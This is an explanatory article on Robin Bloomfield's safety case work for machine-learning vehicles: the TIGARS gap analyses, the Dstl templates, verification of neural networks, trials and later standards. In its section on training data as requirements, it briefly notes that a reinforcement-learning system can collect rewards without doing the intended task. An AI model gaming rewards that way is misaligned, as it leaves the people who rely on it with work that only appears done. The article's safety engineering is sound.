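# Robin Bloomfield's safety case templates and gap analyses for autonomous vehicles and systems

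## Safety cases, vehicle safety standards and the two Adelard projects

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plant, railway signalling and military equipment. Around 2020 Robin Bloomfield, of the London consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, led two projects that tried to extend the practice to vehicles and drones containing machine learning (ML). An ML component, such as a camera-based object detector, learns its behaviour from example data. No engineer has written down how it tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, so many of the usual reasons for trusting software don't apply. TIGARS, a British-Japanese study of autonomous road vehicles, looked for gaps in the existing ways of justifying their safety. The other project, for the British defence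 laboratory Dstl, produced templates, which are generic pieces of a safety case, with explanations, that a team adapts to its own system.

### Why regulators ask for safety cases

Some products, such as seat belts, can be approved with a fixed test. An inspector can check that a belt holds a prescribed load without knowing much about how the factory made it. No such test exists for a reactor protection system. The accident that matters may happen once in a hundred thousand years, so nobody can wait for the statistics, and the design is often one of a kind, so a rule written in advance will miss some of its dangers. Regulators of nuclear, rail and defence systems therefore put the burden of proof on the organisation that builds or runs the system. It has to explain in writing what could go wrong, what prevents it, and why anyone should believe the answer, so that the regulator has specific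 claims to challenge.

In their report for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) follow the British defence standard Def Stan 00-056. Under this standard, a system is acceptably safe when it meets its safety requirements well enough for the duty holders, the people who answer for the risk, to sign it off. That typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Safety cases for British military land systems often come in three parts, covering the requirements, the design, and the system's life in service.

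The same form of argument works for other properties, such as security or reliability, and engineers then call it an assurance case. They need the wider term for components because safety is a property of a whole vehicle in its surroundings. For a camera, they can show only that it meets the requirements on which the vehicle's safety depends.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Adelard's notation for these arguments is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as a test result or a record of past service, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) traces the approach to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held that a claim needs both evidence and a "warrant" connecting the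 evidence to it. CAE permits five kinds of step, called CAE Blocks, which its developers drew from a study of actual safety cases.

An imaginary driverless delivery cart can illustrate all five. The claim "the braking system is adequately safe" can't be tested, because "adequately" has no measure. A *concretion* replaces it with a measurable claim, such as that the fully loaded cart, travelling at 20 km/h, stops within 6 metres of the brake command everywhere on its site.

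A *decomposition* then splits this claim by surface into two sub-claims, that the cart stops within 6 metres on dry tarmac and that it does so on wet tarmac. The split needs a side claim to justify why the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above them. Here, the side claim is that the cart's site has no surface other than tarmac and that the cart never runs when the tarmac is icy. If the cart crosses a wet lawn, the claim above can fail even though both sub-claims remain true.

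The next step on the wet-tarmac branch is a *calculation*. At 20 km/h the cart covers 5.56 metres a second. If the brakes take effect within 0.3 seconds and then slow the cart by at least 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is at most 5.56 × 0.3 + 5.56² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 5.5 metres. But the engineers have measured only a prototype, and the claim is about the braking of the production carts. A *substitution* replaces that claim with the same claim about the prototype. This is justified by a further side claim that the two have the same brakes, tyres and loaded weight.

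*Evidence incorporation* ends the chain with the test report, which records that the loaded prototype decelerated by at least 4.4 m/s² in sixty stops on wet tarmac. The 0.3-second delay and the dry branch need their own evidence. In the Dstl report, Bloomfield and colleagues divide this last step into two claims: that the test report purports to show the result, and that the test report is trustworthy. Competent testers, a sound process and secure records can support the second claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about evidence also needs to be trusted and that the argument can continue this way indefinitely, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

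The Blocks help a reviewer to see which steps are deductive and which are inductive. The cart's stopping distance follows deductively from the delay, the deceleration and the physics, while sixty good stops are inductive evidence that only makes a good sixty-first likely. Most of what could go wrong with the cart is covered by the side claims, which Bloomfield and colleagues often omit from their published diagrams for brevity, though they add that a real case would have to spell them out and justify them. The omission matters more with ML because nobody can list everything that a pedestrian detector's camera might see, whereas the cart's engineers could list every surface on the site.

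### TIGARS and the Dstl templates

Adelard led the TIGARS project with City, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese firm Witz Corporation. According to the University of York's *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS)*, the project began with a joint workshop where the team identified assurance gaps in an experimental vehicle. Trials followed on a "donkey car", a small radio-controlled model, and on a converted golf cart.

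*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) presents the results in eight topic notes across two volumes, published on 28 February 2020. Bloomfield, Gareth Fletcher, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan edited them, and seven more authors from the universities and Witz contributed. The editors intended the notes for engineers new to the field, some of whom knew ML well but had no experience of classical safety engineering, and for engineers at established manufacturers, who knew safety engineering but not ML. They hoped that policy makers would read the notes too.

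Accounts of the funding differ. Both volumes acknowledge partial support from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York runs jointly with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, and additional support from the UK Department for Transport. Bloomfield and colleagues had already thanked the same two bodies in their 2019 article. Adelard's *TIGARS* web page, written after the project ended, lists the York programme and the UK Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure as the joint funders. The acknowledgements date from the project itself and agree with one another, so the Department for Transport's support seems well established. The infrastructure centre may well have contributed too, and the accounts conflict only if the York programme had a single co-funder.

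Dstl sponsored the second work, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). Luke Hinde joined the four TIGARS editors for this report. They finished a first version in August 2020, published an interim version to collect comments, and issued the final 135-page version on 26 February 2021. At two workshops in the summer of 2020, staff from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or to believe its opposite.

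Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a legal form for a will, where the thinking is already done and the user fills in names, with a blank word-processor template, which handles the routine work and leaves the hard part to the writer. Their safety case templates are closer to the second kind. They call the templates scaffolding and explain how to adapt each argument structure. They wrote for engineers developing autonomous systems, chiefly in defence, and for the regulators and duty holders who must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

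Two systems served as test cases: a surveillance drone and a transport vehicle carrying equipment over reasonably well-managed terrain (roads and grass, but not marsh or minefields). Both have only passive defences, such as armour plating, so safety and military need seldom conflict. The authors exclude the ethics and legality of autonomous war-fighting systems, and largely leave the human operator's role and the platforms on which ML software runs to later work. They call the use cases "rather modest", which reflects how hard it was to justify even these.

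### What the vehicle standards cover

In 2020, road vehicle developers had standards to follow as well as safety arguments to write. ISO 26262, the oldest of the three main standards, covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for instance when a brake controller crashes. It requires a disciplined development process, including control of safety requirements and changes, verification, and qualification of software components. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes "nominal performance". A camera that works as built but mistakes a pedestrian in dark clothes for a shadow has no fault in this sense. The current edition is still the second, ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 for the third edition.

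The misjudged pedestrian falls under SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, addresses hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by the limits of what a component can do. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and offers a general argument framework and guidance on design, verification and validation. It excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cybersecurity threats. TIGARS had only the 2019 predecessor to work from. ISO (2022) extended the scope to every level of driving automation, from systems that assist a driver to those that need none, and added a clause on the period after the function enters use. In October 2025 ISO marked this edition for revision too.

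UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole autonomous product. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a claim-based safety case covering essentially everything that affects safety, and includes long lists of prompts for topics the developer might forget. It was still a draft under ballot when the TIGARS team surveyed the field. The third and latest edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision and brought autonomous trucking into scope in March 2023.

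UL 4600 leaves much to the developer. The scope text of the standard, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, so a manufacturer could satisfy every clause and still have a weak argument. The standard requires a security plan but does not cover the details of information security. Bloomfield and colleagues class UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881 as outcome-based, meaning that they set high-level objectives without prescribing exactly how a developer must show that the product meets them.

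### Why conformity could not settle the question for ML

The car industry tends to justify its software by showing that the developers followed the relevant standard. In 2019 Bloomfield and colleagues argued that this was not enough for autonomous systems, because validated standards, policies and guidance for the technology did not exist. They expected forthcoming standards to have an important but indirect role. In the first TIGARS note, Bloomfield and colleagues went further and wrote that for ML components "it is not possible to rely on standards". They proposed to investigate directly whether the system behaves as it should, and to use CAE to combine all the relevant evidence, including compliance with standards.

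Part of this argument would weaken if committees wrote the missing standards, but the rest would still apply. Conformity to a process is useful evidence because experience connects the process with software that works. In conventional software, engineers state a requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, and test that code. This is hard to do with a neural network. Bloomfield and colleagues observe in the Dstl report that a requirement may trace only to the network as a whole, or to a broad set of training data. An auditor can therefore confirm that the paperwork is complete but learn little about whether the network will detect a child behind a parked van.

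The claim-based alternative admits many kinds of evidence, so its rigour depends heavily on the people who review it, whereas two auditors using the same checklist should at least reach the same answer. Even a well-constructed argument is inadequate if nobody knows how to produce the evidence it needs, and TIGARS found that existing verification methods were too immature to support many claims about ML behaviour.

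Makoto Takeyama, Shuji Kinoshita and Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University surveyed the standards in Topic Note 8, in the second volume by Bloomfield and colleagues. They found that different committees were working on the same subjects. The international committees for risk management, software and systems engineering, and artificial intelligence had each published or planned standards on risk management. The AI committee also had a working group on "trustworthiness", which is close to the "dependability" that a committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission already handled. The meaning of "assurance" varied too, since the York programme's body of knowledge defined it as justified confidence and the international standard on systems assurance defined it as the grounds for confidence.

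The Kanagawa paper describes its examples as possible duplication and does not show two standards giving a developer contradictory instructions, so it warns of inconsistency more than it demonstrates it. Its other complaint is that there was no authoritative introduction to the whole field. Information technology firms were entering the market without the car makers' experience, and could concentrate on what they did well while missing basic safety knowledge. The paper also calls for committees to give hard problems, such as testing ML and handling training data, priority over standards that merely restate general rules for a new product.

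### The rules in late 2026

ISO has since addressed ML directly in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which covers the risk that an AI element in a vehicle produces inadequate outputs, as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It concentrates on ML in general, without detailing specific methods such as deep neural networks. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a developer can use to build a convincing assurance claim, but the developer still has to make the argument. Its role is therefore close to the indirect one that Bloomfield and colleagues had predicted.

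ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of a complete automated driving system, from design through validation to activities after deployment. It applies to level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked, and to level 4, where the car needs no such person within set conditions. Systems already in operation or development are exempt. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (April 2026), an engineering paper, describes ISO 26262 and SOTIF as insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and treats UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complements to them. A single ISO subcommittee is responsible for ISO 26262, SOTIF and both new ISO documents, which should limit the duplication that the Kanagawa authors feared. Newcomers still have more to read than in 2020, and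 ISO has already marked both new documents for revision.

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, built around a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 governs the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26, is for the parties to a separate 1998 agreement. The proposed text of No. 26, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to document a comprehensive safety case, test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor its vehicles after deployment. The manufacturer must also run a safety management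 system, an organisation-wide process for controlling risk, which is subject to audit (UN News, 2026).

Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that drafted both instruments, told the Forum in March 2026 that they relied more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The authorities' confidence in a driverless car will therefore depend heavily on how well their assessors can judge a safety argument, including the part about ML.

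The legal force of the rules varies by country. According to the United Nations (2026) notification, the approval regulation enters into force, on the date it specifies, for every party to the agreement that has not objected or declined to apply it. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rule-making. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to pave the way for deployment in Britain, which is weaker than a domestic duty to produce a safety case. In November 2026 the Forum's working party on automated vehicles submitted guidance on applying both instruments, including how a manufacturer should structure its safety case and what evidence it should supply.

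## Gaps found in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles

The TIGARS team searched for gaps by drafting a safety case and seeing where they could not finish it. In Topic Note 1, Bloomfield and colleagues outline a case for a generic autonomous vehicle. They ask how much trust the vehicle needs, whether it merits that trust when it enters service, and whether it will still merit it later. They then work down through the vehicle's architecture to a single ML sensor, where they need to show that the sensor's specified behaviour is right and that the sensor behaves as specified on the road. At each claim, they ask what evidence could support it. Where they have no good answer, team members take up the problem in a separate note.

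This kind of search for gaps depends on which claims the analysts think to make. For instance, the team excluded the supply chain from the project's scope, although autonomous vehicles often contain many parts bought from other companies.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on conventional safety-critical software, where they can work out from the source code what the program will do. In Topic Note 4, Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan point out that engineers can't do this for a neural network, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Researchers needed new properties to prove, and most had settled on pointwise robustness.

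A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a chosen distance η, if f(y) = f(x) for every input y within distance η of x. Distance often means the largest change to any one pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and η is 2, each value has up to five settings. A small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels contains 8,112 values, so it has up to 5^8112 neighbours, and only a proof can cover them all. Researchers became interested in robustness because they had found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture.

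Khlaaf and Ryan could not find any claim in a vehicle's safety case that pointwise robustness would support. A proof of it covers only the images within a distance η of one known image, and nobody can list the images that a vehicle will meet. This distance also doesn't match human perception. Two altered images can be equally far from the original although one looks identical to it and the other badly damaged, so no value of η separates harmless changes from serious ones. The property also assumes an attacker who needs the change to stay invisible, but somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign.

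Later papers disagree about the value of robustness. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) further objects that inputs at which robustness fails must exist, so a researcher who finds no failure in a random sample has merely missed them. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends robustness as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and as a way to end the cycle in which a new attack follows each new defence. Khlaaf and Ryan's verdict seems right for the vehicle but a little too strong for the sensor. A safety case might well need to claim that camera noise doesn't change the detector's output, and a robustness proof bears on that claim, at least for the images checked.

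Reluplex, a verification tool by Guy Katz and colleagues, could prove requirements closer to what a safety engineer wants. It handles networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed combination of units passing on their inputs, the whole network is a linear function. The engineer writes the requirement as linear constraints, and the tool searches for an input that violates it. If it rules out a violation for every combination, the requirement holds for every input in the stated range.

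Katz and colleagues applied the verification technique to ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, describing the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Engineers had already implemented the system as a large lookup table, so they knew what the network should do. They could require, for example, that it never advises a left turn when the other aircraft is within a given range of distances and angles. Nobody can write constraints on a camera's pixel values that define which images contain a pedestrian. Khlaaf and Ryan expected the technique to suit some planning components, but thought vision systems might be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for safety.

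Verification tools have since become faster, but the specification is still missing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. They allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Their object-detection benchmark uses a reduced version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), the family of detectors that TIGARS used. A much smaller network replaces most of the original one, and the images are 52 by 52 pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same reduced version. The property is again a kind of pointwise robustness, requiring that at least one bounding box still identify the same object after any small change to the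 image.

Even this property is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues report that a network for sorting small photographs into ten classes classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. The competition's winning tool could prove it both correct and robust for only 66.0%, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, the winner returned one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool returned 94 such results. A safety case that relied on such a proof would therefore also need to claim that the verifier is trustworthy.

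Another benchmark in the competition partly addresses the missing specification. It joins a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance to one that estimates the distance from the image. A tool can then try to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This requirement concerns a physical distance as well as pixels, but the proof covers only images that the first network can generate, at no more than 64 by 64 pixels. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) finds similar simplifications in other work on camera-based systems, most of which concerns runway landing and lane tracking. None of these sources contains a proof that a road vehicle's detector will find pedestrians.

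### The code around the network

Conventional software loads the network's weights, prepares the images and carries out the arithmetic. To see whether existing tools could check this software, Khlaaf and Ryan analysed YOLO's C and C++ code with Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial program that examines source code without executing it. Witz and Nagoya University had used YOLO in an early prototype of the golf cart's speed control.

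The tool flagged memory leaks, which can cause crashes or corrupt data. It also flagged many places where the code called free(), the C function that releases memory, without checking that the call was valid. Khlaaf and Ryan warn that these unchecked calls could lead the program to load incorrect but plausible weights. The training code contained possible divisions by zero, including where it calculates the loss that training tries to reduce. In a webcam demonstration, two parts of the program could use the same stored image at once. If a vehicle's classifier had that fault, it might miss an object or detect one that wasn't there.

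These findings show that conventional analysis works on ML support code and can expose faults worth fixing, but not that any of the faults ever changed a detection. Khlaaf and Ryan do not say how many warnings there were, and they had yet to trace which detection and training functions the warnings affected, which was their next step. This tracing is harder than usual because a wrong number in a network may or may not visibly change its answer, depending on how sensitive the network is to that number. Even if the code had no faults, the network might not have learned to recognise pedestrians.

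Much ML software is written in Python, for which Khlaaf and Ryan found almost no analysis tools beyond simple style and error checkers. Unlike a variable in C, which has a fixed type, a Python variable can refer to a number at one moment and a list the next, so a tool can't easily work out how data flows through the program. Programmers can add type hints, but Python doesn't enforce them. Khlaaf and Ryan recommended developing better tools or, failing that, rewriting safety-critical Python in a language that engineers can verify.

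AI has since greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of conventional code. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the firm Theorem. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only from particular starting points in the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In Kan's *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent proved 217 lemmas that verify parts of the standard library of Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. *AutoSOUP* (2026) describes automated memory-safety proofs for individual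 components of embedded C software, which is close to what YOLO's code needed.

These results help less with Python itself. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the Anthropic project also used the verification tool Verus to produce a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. A trustworthy interpreter removes one source of error, but the Python program it runs can still be wrong. The rewriting that Khlaaf and Ryan suggested as a fallback may now be the easier remedy.

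### Simulation and trials

If engineers can't prove that a detector works, they have to test it, and road testing alone would take too long. In Topic Note 5, Philippa Ryan, Gareth Fletcher and Kazuki Imai put the human fatality rate at 2 to 3 deaths per billion miles. An autonomous fleet with a fatality rate of r per mile would have a chance of about e^(−rn) of covering n miles without a death. That chance falls to about 5% when n reaches 3/r, so a developer would need 1 to 1.5 billion miles without a death to be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. After a software change, those miles might no longer be relevant. Ryan and colleagues therefore compare four kinds of test.

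| Test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual: software and surroundings both simulated | Can stage accidents safely; possible early in development; potentially repeatable | Artificial sensor data; heavy computing needs; the real system may behave differently |
| Hardware in the loop: real hardware in artificial surroundings | Exercises the real equipment at little risk; potentially repeatable | Inputs still partly artificial; the test room constrains movement and timing |
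| Test track | Real inputs, including unexpected ones; low risk to the public | Less control; hard to repeat; hard to locate faults |
| Public road | Real inputs and real conditions | No control over conditions; more risk to the public; hard to repeat; hard to locate faults |

They tried the first two on the golf cart, which set its speed using YOLO, a stereo camera and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light). The model car was used in a separate study of combining several networks. The virtual tests, in a simulator called ViViD, were less repeatable than expected. The simulated LiDAR ran so slowly that the team kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, the simulator fell about three seconds behind real time every minute. Its timing also varied between runs, so when the team changed the software and repeated a test, they could not assume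 that a different result came from the change.

For the hardware tests, the team ran the cart on rollers in a small room, facing a panel with a printed picture of a car. YOLO often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the car, and it mistook other equipment in the room for a fridge. The team suggested printing a road behind the car or deleting "bed" from YOLO's possible labels. Deleting the label would make the test easier to pass without showing that YOLO recognises cars any better on a road.

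Other problems came from the cart. It sometimes sent an unnecessary brake command because it underestimated an object's distance in a single video frame. After one such command, it had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, which had not shown up in the simulator. The team proposed braking only after several consecutive commands, which would also slightly delay necessary stops. The LiDAR was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

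Ryan and colleagues don't report how many tests they ran or how often each problem occurred, so their experiments provide little evidence about failure rates. Their better-supported finding is that unproven test equipment weakens a safety case even when the vehicle passes. This matters more now that the UN rules call for virtual tests, since a manufacturer who relies on a simulator needs evidence that its results carry over to the road.

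### Failures and changes in service

Tests before release can't show whether a vehicle will stay safe for years. In Topic Note 3, Makoto Takeyama and Yoshiki Kinoshita assume that autonomous vehicles will sometimes fail. Suppliers update ML components, and the vehicle's developers may not know the effects. The vehicle's surroundings also keep changing. A claim about future safety is therefore largely a claim about how people will manage the vehicle throughout its life.

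Takeyama and Kinoshita recommend open systems dependability, an approach to keeping a system trustworthy while it and its surroundings change. The international standard IEC 62853 (2018) divides it into four "process views", each a set of results to achieve across the system's life. *Consensus building* gives the people concerned an explicit agreement about the system, and enough shared understanding to cope with events it doesn't cover. *Accountability achievement* settles in advance who must provide a remedy if somebody breaks the agreement. *Failure response* covers automatic and human reactions to a failure, and the improvements that should follow. *Change accommodation* keeps the system fit for its purpose as requirements and surroundings change.

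The standard is abstract, and vehicle makers had few examples of how to apply it. Takeyama and Kinoshita had a mathematical model of a life cycle in which each step has conditions and each work product includes evidence that it meets them. They were still planning their guidance on the evidence itself.

In Topic Note 2, Yutaka Matsubara and Bloomfield work through a hypothetical service in which a sender loads a parcel into a driverless vehicle and orders the delivery by smartphone. If the vehicle breaks down, it can usually protect the people around it by stopping at the roadside, but the parcel is stranded and the stopped vehicle could cause another accident. Somebody has to warn the people affected, recover the vehicle and send a replacement. Matsubara and Bloomfield conclude that engineers should set resilience requirements for the whole service first and then assign them to its parts.

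Matsubara and Bloomfield began with eight short specifications and modelled the service's functions, including what each function needs and who is responsible for it. They then turned the failure-response results in IEC 62853 into requirements for the service, such as identifying the functions that must continue after a fault. Where the specifications did not meet a requirement, they revised them or recorded why the requirement had to wait. This added more than 20 specifications, partly because the deliberately preliminary first draft left so much out. They did not compare their method with another, applied only one of the standard's four process views, and based their hazard analysis on brainstorming. Some requirements, such as a flexible response to failures, could be judged only once a service was running.

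The safety management and monitoring duties in the 2026 UN rules cover part of this approach, but they fall on the vehicle's manufacturer. A delivery company would still have to work out how to keep its service running when a vehicle stops.

### Attacks

In Topic Note 7, Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and Fletcher argue that a safety case that omits security is incomplete. Engineers often rely on two separate protections because both are unlikely to fail by accident at once, but an attacker may be able to disable them together. They reject the common assumption that a system is safe from attack because it has no outside connection, since systems thought to be isolated often are not. Attackers can also tamper with parts before delivery or with the evidence in the safety case.

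Adelard had developed a security code of practice, which the British standards body BSI published in 2018 as PAS 11281. It covers an organisation's security policy and culture, secure development and design, the upkeep of defences, the handling of incidents, and the organisation's contribution to the security of others. Bloomfield and colleagues applied it to the golf cart, along with one step of a seven-step risk assessment. In that step, they listed how each data flow between components could go wrong, whether by malice or by accident. A missing camera image, for example, could result from broken hardware or tampering with the lens. Either could trigger an unnecessary emergency stop, so they recommended automatic checks that the camera is working and its picture is good enough. They also found that false data sent to the component that sets the target speed could make the cart hit an obstacle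 that its LiDAR had detected.

The team did this analysis on paper and did not attack the cart. The cart was a research vehicle with only preliminary security, so its weaknesses are poor evidence about the security of commercial vehicles. Adelard also applied guidance it had developed itself, although its staff admitted that industry would find PAS 11281 challenging.

The team assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone could buy the vehicle and study it. By October 2026 such expertise was easier to obtain. Anthropic wrote that AI could now easily find and exploit software bugs, and that standard defences were no longer sufficient. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher had recommended reviewing the hazard analysis whenever new information about threats appeared, so an analysis that dismissed an attack in 2020 because it needed rare skills would now be due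 for review.

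## The templates for the overall argument, requirements, hazards and later changes

The Dstl templates address several problems that TIGARS left open. Each diagram in the templates comes with suggested evidence and a table of likely doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues' criteria for a good template included whether it guides users without stopping them from thinking beyond it, and whether a project could produce the evidence.

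### The overall argument

The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The first step replaces it with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements, which engineers can check more directly. This replacement is justified by a side claim that the requirements capture all the behaviour needed for safety. The argument then splits by time into two sub-claims, that the system meets its requirements when it enters service and that it will continue to meet them.

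The side claim matters because the imaginary delivery cart can meet every requirement and still run somebody over if nobody has required it to detect a person lying on the ground. Autonomy also makes the two sub-claims harder to support. At deployment, the evidence about an ML component may leave too much doubt. Later, there may be no human operator to deal with a failure, and software updates may come faster than the usual review and sign-off can handle.

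### Requirements

The requirements template supports the side claim by arguing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

Well-defined requirements are unambiguous, consistent and feasible, among other qualities. Engineers can verify each one and trace it to the part of the design that implements it. The main evidence is a review by suitably qualified people. A requirement such as "always yield to traffic on the left" has the same specification problem that TIGARS found with pedestrians, even though it is clear enough to a driver.

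A complete set of requirements addresses every hazard identified in the safety analysis. It also reflects safety law, policy and standards, and other rules that could affect safety, such as limits on storing personal data. A table that maps each hazard to its requirements can show that the engineers haven't overlooked any known hazards, but they have to address unknown hazards in the hazard analysis.

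Requirements are valid if meeting them would make the risk tolerable and ALARP. To show that the risk would be ALARP, the team lists every control that might reduce it and then decides which are practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, rule out millions of miles of road tests because of the cost and time. The team must also examine its assumptions about other people, for instance that pedestrians always use the crossings.

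The three claims overlap, as the authors acknowledge. Requirements that made the risk tolerable and ALARP could hardly omit a serious hazard, so for safety purposes validity nearly implies completeness. The overlap does little harm, since it gives reviewers two chances to notice a missing requirement, but they shouldn't count the two claims as independent support.

### Training data as requirements

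Engineers can apply the same template to a single ML component, but they then need to decide its detailed requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most of these requirements. They compare this to MATLAB, an engineering program that can automatically generate code from a model the developer builds. The model serves as the specification for the code, much as thousands of labelled images specify what a detector should recognise.

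The usual qualities of a good requirement then become qualities of data. An unambiguous requirement corresponds to a correct label, with a box that fits closely around the whole car. Consistency means labelling similar objects in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and penalties, which must be in proportion to the consequences and must not encourage the system to collect rewards without doing the intended task. The data must also be representative, a quality that ordinary requirements don't need. A team may deliberately include more rare events than the vehicle will meet, but the weather and background noise should match those in service.

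A MATLAB code generator follows known rules, so the model determines what the code does in every case. Training images are a less complete specification because they give the right answer only for those images, and training determines the network's other outputs in a way that is hard to inspect. The team can tag all the training images relevant to one hazard, such as pedestrians half hidden by vans. The tags show that the data include such cases, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that tagging may not give confidence that the network covers those cases completely.

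Validity is also difficult because the requirement has to be a performance threshold that the team can measure, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, and somebody has to convert that threshold into a risk. If a detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in a test set, the danger depends on how long each miss lasts, how fast the vehicle is going and whether another sensor detects the person. The authors conclude that this work needs expertise in both ML and risk management.

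### Hazard analysis

The requirements template relies on a hazard analysis for its list of dangers and possible controls. The hazard template justifies that analysis by its inputs and outputs. The inputs are the process, the people and the criteria for judging risk. The outputs are the hazardous scenarios, their credible causes and the potential controls. The team has to argue that it has identified all of these outputs.

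ML complicates the criteria. A project might define a "remote" failure as one with a likelihood of 10⁻⁵ over a year, but a detector's test score is the share of objects it found in a set of images. Many of the errors that lower that score would be harmless in service. The usual distinction between people involved with the system and everyone else is also less clear when the vehicle has no operator.

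For hazard analysis, Bloomfield and colleagues accept established techniques such as fault trees and structured brainstorming, and expect teams to add simulation. An off-the-shelf simulator that was not meant for safety-critical use may be hard to justify. Without an operator, the team has fewer operating procedures it can use to control hazards, and a new control can introduce new failures.

The outputs are harder to justify than the inputs. The authors concede that completeness is hard to demonstrate for qualitative analysis, and they base the claim of completeness largely on continuing review by appropriate people. The analysts' competence is already one of the inputs, so if they all lack experience of, say, snow on a camera lens, both halves of the argument fail.

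### Changes after deployment

The template for adaptation supports the claim that the system will stay safe. It follows the open systems dependability standard that TIGARS had recommended and has three main parts.

The first part is that the changes agreed by the people concerned are adequate. It largely repeats the requirements template but adds an assessment of each change's effects. For instance, a modified ML component may need extra protection elsewhere in the vehicle. The team should also assess the risk of leaving the system alone, which may be greater if somebody has found a critical flaw.

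The second part is that engineers implement and deploy the changes correctly. For a retrained network, Bloomfield and colleagues expect tests showing that it performs at least as well as the old one. Average performance could stay the same even if the new version recognised more cars but fewer cyclists. They suggest releasing changes to a few vehicles first. Different versions may then share the road, and the team has to show that they interact safely. In their worked diagram, the doubt about whether the team has re-verified the ML component adequately remains unanswered, because the evidence might not be strong enough.

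The third part is that the organisation has the means to manage change. It must respond immediately to a broken component or an attack, within a development cycle to a security flaw, and over years to new laws. Regular reviews should check old assumptions, such as how often a hazard was expected to occur. The arrangements for managing change will themselves need to change, as will the arrangements for changing those, and so on, but the template covers only one further level.

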